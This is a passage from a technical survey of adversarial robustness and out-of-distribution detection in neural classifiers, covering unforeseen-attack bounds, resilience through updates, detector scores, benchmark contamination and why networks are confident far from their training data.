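All three do far better than the network trained only on L2 changes, which scored 1.2%. Average accuracy under attack is almost the same in each row, so the main choice is how much ordinary accuracy and computing time to give up for better worst-case accuracy. The random method gets most of the benefit in about a fifth of the time.

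However, these scores are for attacks that the networks had trained on. For unforeseen attacks, the evidence is mixed. When Kang and colleagues trained on L∞ and L2 changes together, the mUAR rose only from 50.7 to 50.9, for twice the computation. Against Elastic attacks, training on L∞ and Elastic together did worse than training on Elastic alone at moderate strength. The learned noise in the later version of the paper did better, so how attacks are combined may matter as much as how many there are.

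Text models show similar gaps. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) covers models that assign scores to text, including the reward models used to train language models. Some attacks on these models swap words or word fragments, and others insert content. Training against swaps did not reliably help against inserted content. Training on inserted content gave the clearest protection against it but usually transferred less well to swaps, except in reward models, where it also gave considerable protection against swaps. Unlike in the image experiments, adversarial training often improved robustness without making the models worse at their ordinary work.

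*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, a September 2026 paper on images, still describes the gains from earlier approaches as limited. These approaches include training on several threats, new training objectives, larger networks and combinations of networks. The paper says that the last two require too much computation for practical use.

### A bound for unforeseen attacks

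Training on one threat model sometimes helps with another, and Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal tried to work out when it should. They call the threat model used in training S and the attacker's actual threat model T, and they assume that T allows every change that S does, and more. The network's expected worst-case losses under the two are L_S and L_T. Under this assumption L_T is at least as large as L_S, and the designer wants to know how much larger it might be.

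Their answer depends on how much an attacker can move the network's features. They split the network f into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a classifier g, which turns those numbers into an answer. The variation of h under T is

V(h, T) = the average, over images x, of the largest ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ for any x₁ and x₂ that T allows as versions of x

and the bound is

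L_T(f) − L_S(f) ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

Here σ limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change as the output changes. The worst image under S and the worst image under T are both versions of x that T allows, so on average their features differ by no more than the variation. Multiplying the variation by σ bounds the average difference in output, and multiplying that result by ρ bounds the average difference in loss. If σ and ρ are both 1 and the variation is 0.3, the unforeseen attack can add at most 0.3 to the average loss.

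The designer doesn't know T and so can't measure V(h, T). The paper therefore assumes that there is an "expansion function" s such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor under consideration, where s falls to zero as V(h, S) does. The designer can then lower the bound for T by reducing variation under S, even without knowing s.

Whether s exists depends on the two threat models and on the kind of network. If S contains only the unaltered image, the variation under S is always zero, whatever happens under T, so s does not exist in general. For L_p limits and linear feature extractors whose sensitivity doesn't differ too much between directions, the researchers proved that s exists and is a straight line. They have no such proof for neural networks, but when they measured 315 saved copies of ResNet-18 networks for each training attack, a line with a fairly small slope bounded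 the variation in all of them.

So the designer can use the theorem without describing the unknown attack, but must still assume that features stable under S will also be reasonably stable under T. That is plausible when T is a slightly larger L∞ limit, but much less so when T is, say, a new kind of image forgery. The researchers also warn that the bound can be too loose to predict the actual loss well.

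Their method, variation regularization, adds a penalty proportional to V(h, S) to the min-max objective. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on L∞ changes from 2.5% to 12.6% under the worst of several attacks, most of them unforeseen, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 83% to 73%. For a network trained on L2 changes, accuracy under warping rose from under 1% to 34%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about three points. The last row of the ImageNet-UA table above gives results for the same penalty.

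Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues extended the theory in 2025 to pairs of attacks where neither includes the other. They penalized the distance between the network's logits for the original image and its logits for the attacked one. With this penalty, the L2-trained network's accuracy rose from 2% to 48% under warping and from 1.2% to 31% under the worst of the four attacks. Training took twice as long, and accuracy on unattacked images fell by less than two percentage points.

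Results were much worse with twelve kinds of attack instead of four. In the main comparison of penalties, no network got more than 8.4% accuracy under the worst attack for each image. The network that reached 8.4% had a penalty that used random noise in place of an attack. This penalty lowered accuracy on the L∞ attack that the network had trained on, but it raised worst-case accuracy more than the carefully optimized penalties did.

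### Updating after a new attack

In *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) doubt that one fixed model will ever withstand every present and future attack, and argue that defenders could plan to repair the model instead. They cite a 2023 benchmark in which the best available defense was right 3.3% of the time under the worst attack. The usual definition of robustness treats a successful new attack as a final failure, but a company with a deployed filter can learn about the attack and change the filter.

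They call this ability resilience. Under their definition, the error on unaltered inputs must always stay below δ_c, and the error on attacks seen before must stay below δ_k. A new attack may raise the error up to a higher limit, δ_u, but the defender must bring it back to δ_k within a time Δt.

This reply makes it much less important for the original list of threats to be complete, since the designer can add to it later. It is convincing where a single failure does little harm and attackers repeat themselves, as with spam or pirated video. It offers little help when the first failure is a car hitting someone.

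Even where single failures are tolerable, they can add up. If attackers sent 1,000 warped images a day to a filter with the same error rates as the 2025 CIFAR-10 networks, it would get about 980 wrong every day with plain L2 training, or about 520 with the penalty, until the update arrived. The defender therefore still needs some protection against unforeseen attacks, which is why the definition includes δ_u.

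The wait can also be much longer than Δt. Dai, Xiang and colleagues propose a simpler problem as a first step, in which the defender eventually learns exactly how each new attack works. There, the error may stay as high as δ_u for as long as the attacker knows an attack that the defender doesn't. The countdown starts only when the defender finds out, perhaps from a published paper or the company's own security team, so an attacker who keeps the attack secret can delay it indefinitely.

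The update can be quick, but training on only the newest attack reduces robustness to earlier ones. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues started with their L2-trained network and introduced warping, L∞ and recoloring attacks one after another, fine-tuning the network (training it a little further) after each. When they used only the newest attack, accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 70% to 45% after the first update. Accuracy under warping fell from 55% to 11% after the second update and to 4% after the third.

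Mixing old attacks into each update and adding the penalty on logits prevented most of this forgetting. After the third update, the network scored 35% under the worst of the four attacks, close to the 37% of the best network trained on all four from the start. Each update took about three hours, while training the latter took 61. But on two other sets of images, training from scratch gave better results than updating. The three hours also exclude the time needed to discover the attack, work out how to reproduce it and check the repaired network.

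In those experiments, the defender could generate as many labeled examples of a new attack as necessary. A real defender may have only a few suspicious inputs, without labels or the original images, and attackers may send misleading ones to corrupt the update. Dai, Xiang and colleagues suggest that a detector could flag possible new attacks so that a person can label some of them for training. They note that the detector would itself need to withstand attacks. It would also have to recognize that something was wrong before anyone had described the attack.

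## How out-of-distribution detectors score an input

An out-of-distribution detector has to recognize attacks, objects and sensor faults that nobody has described, using little more than the trained network and its training data. Most detectors leave the network unchanged and compute a single score from its output or its intermediate features. The common scores are based on different assumptions about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones, so they can give conflicting results for the same image.

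### Confidence and energy

The simplest detector flags an input x if the classifier's confidence, which researchers also call the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is too low. Like softmax itself, this score discards the overall level of the logits. The energy score keeps it. With logits z₁, z₂ and so on,

E(x) = −log [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …]

Large logits give a very negative energy, so the detector flags x if the energy of x is too high. Here are three invented inputs to a classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits. One detector flags inputs with confidence below 0.8, and the other flags inputs with energy above −5.

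| Logits | Confidence | Energy | Flagged for low confidence | Flagged for high energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 1, 0 | 0.99 | −6.0 | No | No |
| 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | −2.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 12, 11.5, 11 | 0.51 | −12.7 | Yes | No |

The last two inputs get the same confidence because their logits differ by 10 for every class. A natural reading is that the input with low logits fits no class well, like a photograph of an airplane, while the one with high logits fits all three, like a photograph of a cat, a dog and a rabbit together. The high-logit input has the most familiar energy score in the table. That is fine if the goal is only to catch unfamiliar inputs, but a system that has to name one animal should probably still abstain on it.

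Energy can also help detect an unfamiliar input that the network classifies with high confidence. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) compares an in-distribution image with a photograph of a house number, which the network had no class for. The network's confidence was 1.0 for the first image and 0.99 for the second, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11, so a threshold of −9 would separate them.

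Ordinary training doesn't teach a network to keep its logits low for unfamiliar inputs, since adding 10 to every logit leaves the usual training loss unchanged. In practice, though, the overall level of the logits does help distinguish unfamiliar inputs. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* found that two closely related scores, energy and the largest logit, tended to do best on small benchmarks. Unfamiliar images also tended to produce features of smaller magnitude, which may explain this result.

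### Distance from the training data

Another family of detectors ignores the logits and asks how far an input's features h(x) are from those of the training images. The features usually come from the layer just before the logits. The Mahalanobis detector works like this:

1. Run the training images through the network and record their features.
2. Average the features for each class c to get a class mean, μ_c.
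3. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much the features vary around their class means and which of them vary together.
4. For a new image, compute d_c(x) = (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c) for every class, and use the smallest value as the score.

The covariance matrix makes a deviation count for more where the training images vary little. Suppose there are two features, which vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within each class. An image that is 2 away from the cat mean on the first feature scores (2/2)² = 1. One that is 2 away on the second scores (2/0.5)² = 16, even though its ordinary distance from the mean is the same. A recent version called Mahalanobis++ first rescales every image's list of features to length 1.

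The nearest-neighbor detector stores the features of the training images instead of computing means and a covariance. For a new image, it finds the k closest stored feature vectors and uses the distance to the kth as the score. The two methods can disagree when a class has several clusters. If half of the training cats are curled up and half are standing, the cat mean may lie in an empty region between the two groups. An input that lands there has a small Mahalanobis distance but is far from every training cat. The nearest-neighbor method needs more memory and has to search the stored features for every input.

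*No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) uses two toy datasets to show that neither confidence nor distance is better in general. Each dataset has two classes of points in a plane, which both a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbor rule can tell apart perfectly. In the first, the unfamiliar points are far from both the training points and the boundary between the classes. The classifier is therefore more confident about them than about familiar points, so confidence has an AUROC of 0, while distance has an AUROC of 1. In the second, the unfamiliar points are close to the boundary and to a few stray training points. Confidence has an AUROC of 1 on this dataset, and distance has an AUROC of 0.325, which is worse than guessing.

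### Disagreement and likelihood

Neither confidence nor energy uses more than one network's opinion. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting points. All of them learn to agree on the training data, and the hope is that they will disagree elsewhere. A common measure uses the entropy H, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same amount:

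disagreement(x) = H(average of the networks' probabilities) − average of each network's H

Suppose ten networks classify two photographs as cat or dog. For the first, all ten assign 50% to each label. For the second, five assign 99% to cat and five assign 99% to dog. The average is 50/50 for both photographs, but the disagreement is 0 for the first and 0.64 for the second, so a detector that measures disagreement could flag only the second. Ten networks take about ten times as much computation to train and run as one, and this method misses inputs on which they all make the same mistake.

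A generative model offers what sounds like the most direct score, since it estimates how probable the input itself is. Some of these models predict each pixel from the ones before it, which gives the likelihood of the whole image:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

An OOD input should have a low likelihood. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested this with PixelCNN++, a model of this kind trained on CIFAR-10. It detected one kind of random noise perfectly. But for photographs of house numbers its AUROC was 0.16, meaning that in about 84% of random pairs the house number got a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 image. The next section discusses why this happens. One remedy is to use the ratio of the image's likelihood under the main model to its likelihood under a second model. In a comparison in *Uncertainty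 in Machine Learning* (2026), this ratio separated familiar from unfamiliar data better than likelihood alone.

### Training on collected outliers

Outlier exposure changes the network as well as the score. The designer collects images from outside the task and trains the network to have low confidence on them. For a classifier with k classes, training minimizes

the average of L(f(x), y) over training examples + λ × the average of −(1/k) Σ_c log p_c(x′) over outliers x′

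Here p_c(x′) is the probability the network gives class c for an outlier x′. The second term is smallest when every class gets probability 1/k. With ten classes, it is 2.30 for an even split and 4.15 if one class gets 91% and the others 1% each. The weight of this term is λ, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich set to 0.5 for images.

Outlier exposure fine-tuned CIFAR-10 classifiers on varied photographs from the web, after removing any that also appeared in CIFAR. Before this fine-tuning, a detector that used confidence to catch 95% of unfamiliar images also rejected 34.9% of ordinary ones. Afterward, it rejected 9.5%. For Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the rate fell from 66.3% to 14.0%.

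Training on collected outliers is meant to teach a network a narrower idea of what is familiar, so that it can also flag outliers nobody collected. The collection therefore doesn't have to include the danger, although gathering it resembles listing dangers in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues kept their test outliers separate from their training outliers and didn't tune the method to the test sets. In one experiment, they trained a classifier of house numbers with everyday photographs as outliers, then tested whether it could detect emoji and other icons. Training with the photographs cut its false positive rate at 95% recall from 11.4% to 0.3%.

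Their experiments also show that some collections of outliers work much better than others. When they made outliers by adding noise to images, the network learned to spot the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. CIFAR-10 images were almost useless as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. Variety seemed to matter more than quantity, since 50,000 of the web photographs did nearly as well as the larger sample.

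Later evidence is less favorable to the defense. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* attributes much of outlier exposure's success on small benchmarks to overlap in feature space between the training and test outliers, and finds that the method struggles on larger benchmarks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion. Its CIFAR-100 network, trained on outliers that resembled one of the harder test sets, had an AUROC of 0.88 on the harder sets, against 0.81 for the best detector without outliers. On easier test sets that looked quite different from the training outliers, it scored 0.81, and several methods without outliers did better. On the easier sets for a 200-class version of ImageNet, outlier exposure did slightly worse than plain confidence, at 0.89 against 0.90.

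The house-number result is good evidence that detection can extend beyond the outlier collection, but digits are a very narrow domain, and plain confidence already did well on them. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) says that the method can fall short when the familiar data are highly diverse or the anomalies are subtle. So outlier exposure doesn't require a list of threats, but the choice of outliers still influences which threats the network detects.

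### Tuning a detector on unfamiliar data

Even a detector that doesn't change the network may need out-of-distribution (OOD) examples to choose its settings. ODIN, for instance, divides the logits by a temperature and slightly alters the input before computing confidence, so the temperature and the size of the alteration both need to be set. The original Mahalanobis detector combined distances from several layers of the network, using weights tuned on OOD examples. According to Zhang and colleagues, several early papers tuned such settings on their test data.

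*Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) reports that a detector's performance can vary a lot with the dataset used to tune it. A designer who doesn't know what inputs the detector will face can't tell which dataset is right.

In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much of the benefit of tuning carries over to new kinds of input. They compared detectors fitted on half of an OOD dataset with detectors fitted on other OOD datasets, testing both on the remaining half. The table gives average AUROCs. For the single constant, the "usual" figure comes from the common practice of tuning on a separate validation dataset.

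| What the designer fits | ImageNet, usual test | ImageNet, new dataset | CIFAR-100, usual test | CIFAR-100, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| One constant | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Weights on 13 summary numbers | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weights on all the features | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.75 |

A detector with weights fitted on all the features looks almost perfect under the usual test, but on CIFAR-100 it does worse than an unfitted detector when the outliers are new. The fitted detector has largely learned to recognize one outlier dataset. If that dataset's images lie near the classes "lamp" and "bowl", for example, the detector can learn to flag anything near those classes. Lee and Kang tested this explanation by sorting each image's distances to the classes, which hides which class each distance belongs to. With 13 fitted weights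 on ImageNet, the gap between the usual test and the test on new outliers then fell from about 0.11 to 0.02.

In these experiments, tuning one constant on a validation set did no harm, but it gained almost nothing over the detector that needs no tuning. Lee and Kang also tried choosing the constant without OOD data, by retraining the classifier on subsets of its classes. On CIFAR-100, the chosen constant varied tenfold depending on the subset.

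### How OpenOOD builds its tests

To compare detectors, researchers need some images that count as familiar and others that count as unfamiliar. OpenOOD, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, treats a dataset such as CIFAR-10 as familiar and whole other datasets as unfamiliar. It divides the unfamiliar datasets into near sets, which are hard to tell from the familiar images, and far sets, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show objects of other classes. The far sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near sets differed from the familiar data only in their classes, while far sets also differed obviously in style.

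Version 1.5 removes images it can identify as overlapping with the familiar classes. It also keeps separate OOD images for training, tuning and testing, with different classes in each. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that the researchers couldn't sort test sets into near and far by subject, so they sorted them by how hard they were for detectors, which makes ImageNet's near sets harder by definition.

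Another test, called full-spectrum detection, adds images of familiar classes whose appearance has changed, such as blurred or otherwise corrupted photographs, drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects, and newly collected photographs. A detector should accept these images and still flag new classes. In this test, most detectors' AUROC on near sets fell by more than ten percentage points, and the AUROC of plain confidence fell from 0.76 to 0.61.

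### Does any detector lead?

The table gives AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5 for some of the scores described above. It also includes ASH, which removes a large share of a late layer's activations and computes the energy from the rest.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
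| Mahalanobis | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ASH | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 |

ASH is the best of the five on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods and found no consistent winner. The choice of network also matters, since ASH did much worse when they replaced the ImageNet network with transformers, a newer design. The amount of training data matters too. Tajwar and colleagues compared detectors on 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, and Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12 pairs when the network was trained on all the images, but on only 3 when it was trained on a tenth of them.

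Newer detectors and larger networks have improved the scores without producing a clear leader. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a strong ImageNet classifier, using 15 sets of unfamiliar images. Seven detectors came first on at least one set. Mahalanobis++ came first most often, on seven of the 15, although the original Mahalanobis method had been the weakest of the five in the OpenOOD table on ImageNet. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also presents a new detector as steady on average rather than the best on every dataset.

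Rozumnyi and colleagues built the hardest of the 15 sets from 655 pictures in ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of ImageNet's thousand classes, such as a small aquarium fish labeled "electric ray". Even the best combination of a classifier trained on ImageNet and one of the 21 detectors accepted 64% of these pictures when it was set to accept 95% of familiar images.

The researchers got better results by listing things that might turn up. They used models that measure how well a picture matches a written label, and scored each picture by

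s(x) = (total match with the known class names) / (total match with the known class names and with a list of outside names)

A picture with a low score resembles the outside names more, so the detector flags it. Here is how often SigLIP2-g, one of these models, wrongly accepted an unfamiliar picture, again at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

| List of outside names | Unfamiliar pictures accepted |
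|---|---|
| None (best score from the known class names alone) | 71.8% |
| 5,000 words from a general dictionary | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 near relatives of the known classes, suggested by a language model | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar pictures | 6.0% |

This is good evidence for naming in advance the objects that might appear, at least when the unfamiliar objects closely resemble familiar ones. The detector in the last row isn't usable in practice, because its designer would have to know already which unfamiliar objects will appear. But the third row shows that a long list of guesses can help a lot, and a language model can write that list without anyone having this knowledge.

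### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar sets

Many images in the main out-of-distribution test sets for ImageNet classifiers show objects from ImageNet's own classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found this in *In or Out?* by checking 400 random images from each set. For example, Places, a set of scenes, included hayfields, although "hay" is an ImageNet class. The table combines Bitterwolf and colleagues' counts with the best results of Rozumnyi and colleagues on the same sets.

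| Test set | Pictures that show a familiar object | Pictures accepted by the best of 21 detectors |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |

The benchmark counts every accepted picture as a mistake. A detector that judged every picture in Places correctly would accept about 60% of them and appear much worse than the winner, which accepted 25%. On a combined set of hand-cleaned pictures from eleven older collections, the best detector accepted 12.2%.

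Contamination can also change which detector looks better. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a photograph of a flying fox (a kind of bat) with oranges in the background. A strong network recognized the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the benchmark penalized its high confidence. A weaker network labeled the picture "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the benchmark counted as a correct detection. When the researchers removed contaminated pictures from Species, the share of pictures that a Mahalanobis detector accepted fell by 33 percentage points, compared with 26 for plain confidence.

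They responded with NINCO, a set of 5,879 pictures that they checked one by one. OpenOOD v1.5 uses NINCO as one of its two near sets for ImageNet. About two in five pictures in the other set, SSB-hard, show something familiar, so the near scores for ImageNet in the earlier table are probably too low.

A mistake in building a test can change the result even more. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector meant to flag memos as an unfamiliar class of document. The network had trained on memos, so the detector had correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC was 0.911. A check for the same fault in 24 standard pairs of datasets flagged one pair, which was hard but not faulty, so this error doesn't seem to be widespread.

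### Choosing a test means choosing a shift

Even with cleaner pictures, someone has to choose which unfamiliar things belong in a test. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that they couldn't pick NINCO's classes at random, because there is no way to sample randomly from everything that might turn up. A benchmark's average therefore measures performance only on the mixture its makers chose. Critics of OOD detection can argue that people still have to list dangers in advance to test a detector, even though they don't need the list to build one.

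A list of tests is arguably less restrictive than a list of threats to train on, because the detector will score any input, including kinds that appear in no benchmark. Its false-positive rate can also be measured without naming anything unfamiliar, since a sample of ordinary inputs is enough to set a threshold that flags only 5% of them. But recall always depends on the inputs that the detector has to catch. A designer would choose nearest neighbors over ASH after testing on CIFAR-10, but ASH after testing on ImageNet.

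Tajwar and colleagues conclude that the general problem of OOD detection may be too broad, and suggest studying narrower settings in which methods perform consistently. Their conclusion gives considerable support to the view that dangers should be named in advance, though a designer can name a setting, such as a new disease in chest X-rays, without naming the disease. The designer still has to consider surprises outside that setting. Bitterwolf and colleagues made simple artificial images alongside NINCO to test for problems such as a failed camera. Many detectors had trouble with these images, especially those that did well on natural photographs.

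## Why a classifier can be confident about inputs unlike its training data

A detector that relies on low confidence works only if the network becomes less confident when an input is unfamiliar. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common kind, become more confident instead if the inputs are extreme enough.

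### The ReLU theorem

A ReLU network alternates weighted sums with a function, ReLU, that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and these weights and the constant change only when a sum passed to ReLU changes sign. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, with one linear formula for the logits in each.

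Now take almost any input x and multiply every pixel by a growing number α.

1. The inputs αx lie on a straight line leading away from zero. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to a region once it has left. There are only finitely many regions, so the line eventually enters one and stays there.
2. In that region, the logit for class k is α·s_k + a_k, where s_k and a_k don't depend on α.
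3. If class k has the largest s, its lead over another class j is α(s_k − s_j) + (a_k − a_j), which grows without limit.
4. Softmax depends only on these leads, so the confidence in class k approaches 1.

Suppose s is 2 for cat and 1 for dog, and the constants are zero. The logits (2, 1) give a confidence of 0.73 for cat. Multiplying the input by ten gives logits of (20, 10) and a confidence above 0.9999, although the picture contains no new evidence of a cat. Nonzero constants can delay this effect but not prevent it. If they add 3 to the dog logit, the original input has logits (2, 4) and is classified as a dog, but the scaled input has logits (20, 13) and is classified as a cat with a confidence of 0.999.

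The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional or residual layers, ReLU or a close variant of it, and the usual kinds of pooling. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It doesn't cover standard transformers, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. Temperature scaling doesn't help, since dividing the logits by a constant only means α has to be larger.

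Hein and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that no technique based on the classifier's output can identify these inputs. If s is −1 for cat and −2 for dog, the enlarged input gets logits of −10 and −20. The classifier's confidence is still above 0.9999, but the input's energy is 10, which an energy detector would flag. With positive logits, however, neither energy nor confidence identifies the input.

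High confidence far from the data isn't inevitable for classifiers in general. An older design, the radial basis function network, computes each logit as

f_k(x) = Σ_l w_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

where the x_l are training examples. Far from all of them, every exponential is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of K classes gets a probability of about 1/K. Hein and colleagues call it an important open problem to get a similar guarantee for neural networks.

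The theorem also requires inputs of unlimited size, but pixels have a maximum brightness. To test whether the theorem matters in practice, the researchers multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The multiplied images had pixels outside the permitted range, so the researchers clipped those pixels back into range. On each of four datasets, the network was still more than 95% confident about over 98% of the clipped images. The proof doesn't guarantee this result, but the procedure finds confident mistakes among valid images.

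### The wrong-questions argument

Even if confidence always fell far from the data, many unfamiliar inputs are not far away in any sense that the network represents. Li and colleagues, whose paper began as a position paper at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, argue that this makes classifiers the wrong tool for OOD detection. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OOD detection asks whether an input came from a different distribution.
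2. Training on known classes rewards a classifier only for features that help tell those classes apart.
3. A detector based on confidence therefore asks which known label fits, and how clearly. A detector based on features asks whether the input's features are unusual.
4. A familiar input can be ambiguous or unusual, and an unfamiliar input can have ordinary features that clearly favor one label.
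5. So these detectors make errors that no better formula for the score can remove.

A small experiment illustrates the second premise. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its training didn't require it to distinguish dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. A Mahalanobis detector got an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

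To measure the problem on ImageNet, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images. On the harder test sets, even the oracle couldn't separate the two cleanly. They treat its error as the minimum error for any feature-based detector. This is a reasonable estimate, but a nonlinear detector could in principle do better by using differences that a linear one misses.

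Much of the error above this floor came from features that don't help detection. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose which directions in feature space to keep, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best on one set of unfamiliar images did worse on others, so a designer who has only the training data can't know which to keep.

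Confidence-based detectors failed in both ways the fourth premise describes. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are familiar but ambiguous, and the AUROC for telling them from unfamiliar images was only about 0.6. Classifiers were also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs. Across 14 models, when the usual logit-based scores were set to accept 95% of familiar images, they also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

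They also tested a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted more than 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset it hadn't been trained on. This is weaker evidence, because SNLI has the same three-way classification task, with sentences from another source. The model's confidence may often have been justified, and rejecting all of SNLI would have been unhelpful.

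Li and colleagues then go through the common remedies.

| Remedy | What they found |
|---|---|
| Add a confidence score to a feature score | Helped some models on textures, with no clear gain on two other test sets |
| Train for low confidence on collected outliers | Improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy on familiar classes with changed appearance by over 10% |
| Measure disagreement among plausible models | Detection got worse as the amount of training data grew |
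| Add an "other" class | With cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", the network recognized bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice |
| Use larger models and more data | The largest model still had over 5% error from indistinguishable features on a hard test set |

The argument about disagreement is the most debatable. Li and colleagues reason that with unlimited training data only one model remains plausible, so disagreement vanishes even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. Their experiment fits this account, but it used a single linear layer on fixed features, and enough data will determine such a layer's predictions on all inputs. Flexible networks can agree on every familiar input and still differ on unfamiliar ones, because data from the training distribution don't constrain their predictions on those inputs.

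A detector can be useful even if it measures only an indirect sign of what we want to know, just as a thermometer can help reveal an infection by measuring fever. Li and colleagues show that this sign is often misleading, though how often depends on the inputs. Their argument is strongest for new classes that resemble known ones.

Balachandran's audit of the benchmark with the mislabeled memos gives this diagnosis some independent support. The audit also covered 19 settings with correctly built tests, in which a linear reader given labeled unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. The information needed to separate them was therefore present, but detectors without such examples could not locate it, and none matched the reader. For newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the reader scored 0.88 and the detectors between 0.51 and 0.60.

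### High likelihood for foreign images

A density model can also misjudge unfamiliar inputs, even though it learns how probable inputs are instead of which label fits. The model in the previous section gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than images like those it had trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found the same with three kinds of generative model and studied one of them, Glow, in the most detail. Glow transforms images into simple random noise by reversible steps, which lets researchers compute the likelihood exactly.

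After training on CIFAR-10, Glow averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on images of house numbers. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood, so the model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of images it was trained on. An image has 3,072 color values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, or a density about 2^3,300 times as high. Averaging five models didn't help. Single-color images got an even higher likelihood. A model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely than house numbers.

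One explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 images. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the difference in average log-likelihood for a simplified version of Glow:

average log p(foreign) − average log p(training) ≈ ½ Σ_i c_i (variance of value i in foreign images − its variance in training images)

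Here c_i is the curvature of the log-density at the average image. In this model c_i is negative, because the density decreases away from its center, so images from outside the training data get a higher likelihood if their variance is smaller. The approximation is crude, but making images grayer, which reduces their variance, did raise their likelihood, as it predicts.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, show that the effect can occur without a neural network. If the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model has learned that curve perfectly, then foreign data with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 have an average log-density of −0.92 under the model, compared with −1.42 for the training data. The foreign data have a higher average because they are concentrated near the peak of the curve.

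A related explanation is that, in high dimensions, samples can be very rare where the density is highest. If 3,072 independent values each follow a standard bell curve, the density is highest where all of them are zero. But there is so little volume near that point that almost every sample lies about 55 units away from it. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes checking whether an input lies in the "typical set", the region that samples actually come from. This test can flag inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. However, its results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

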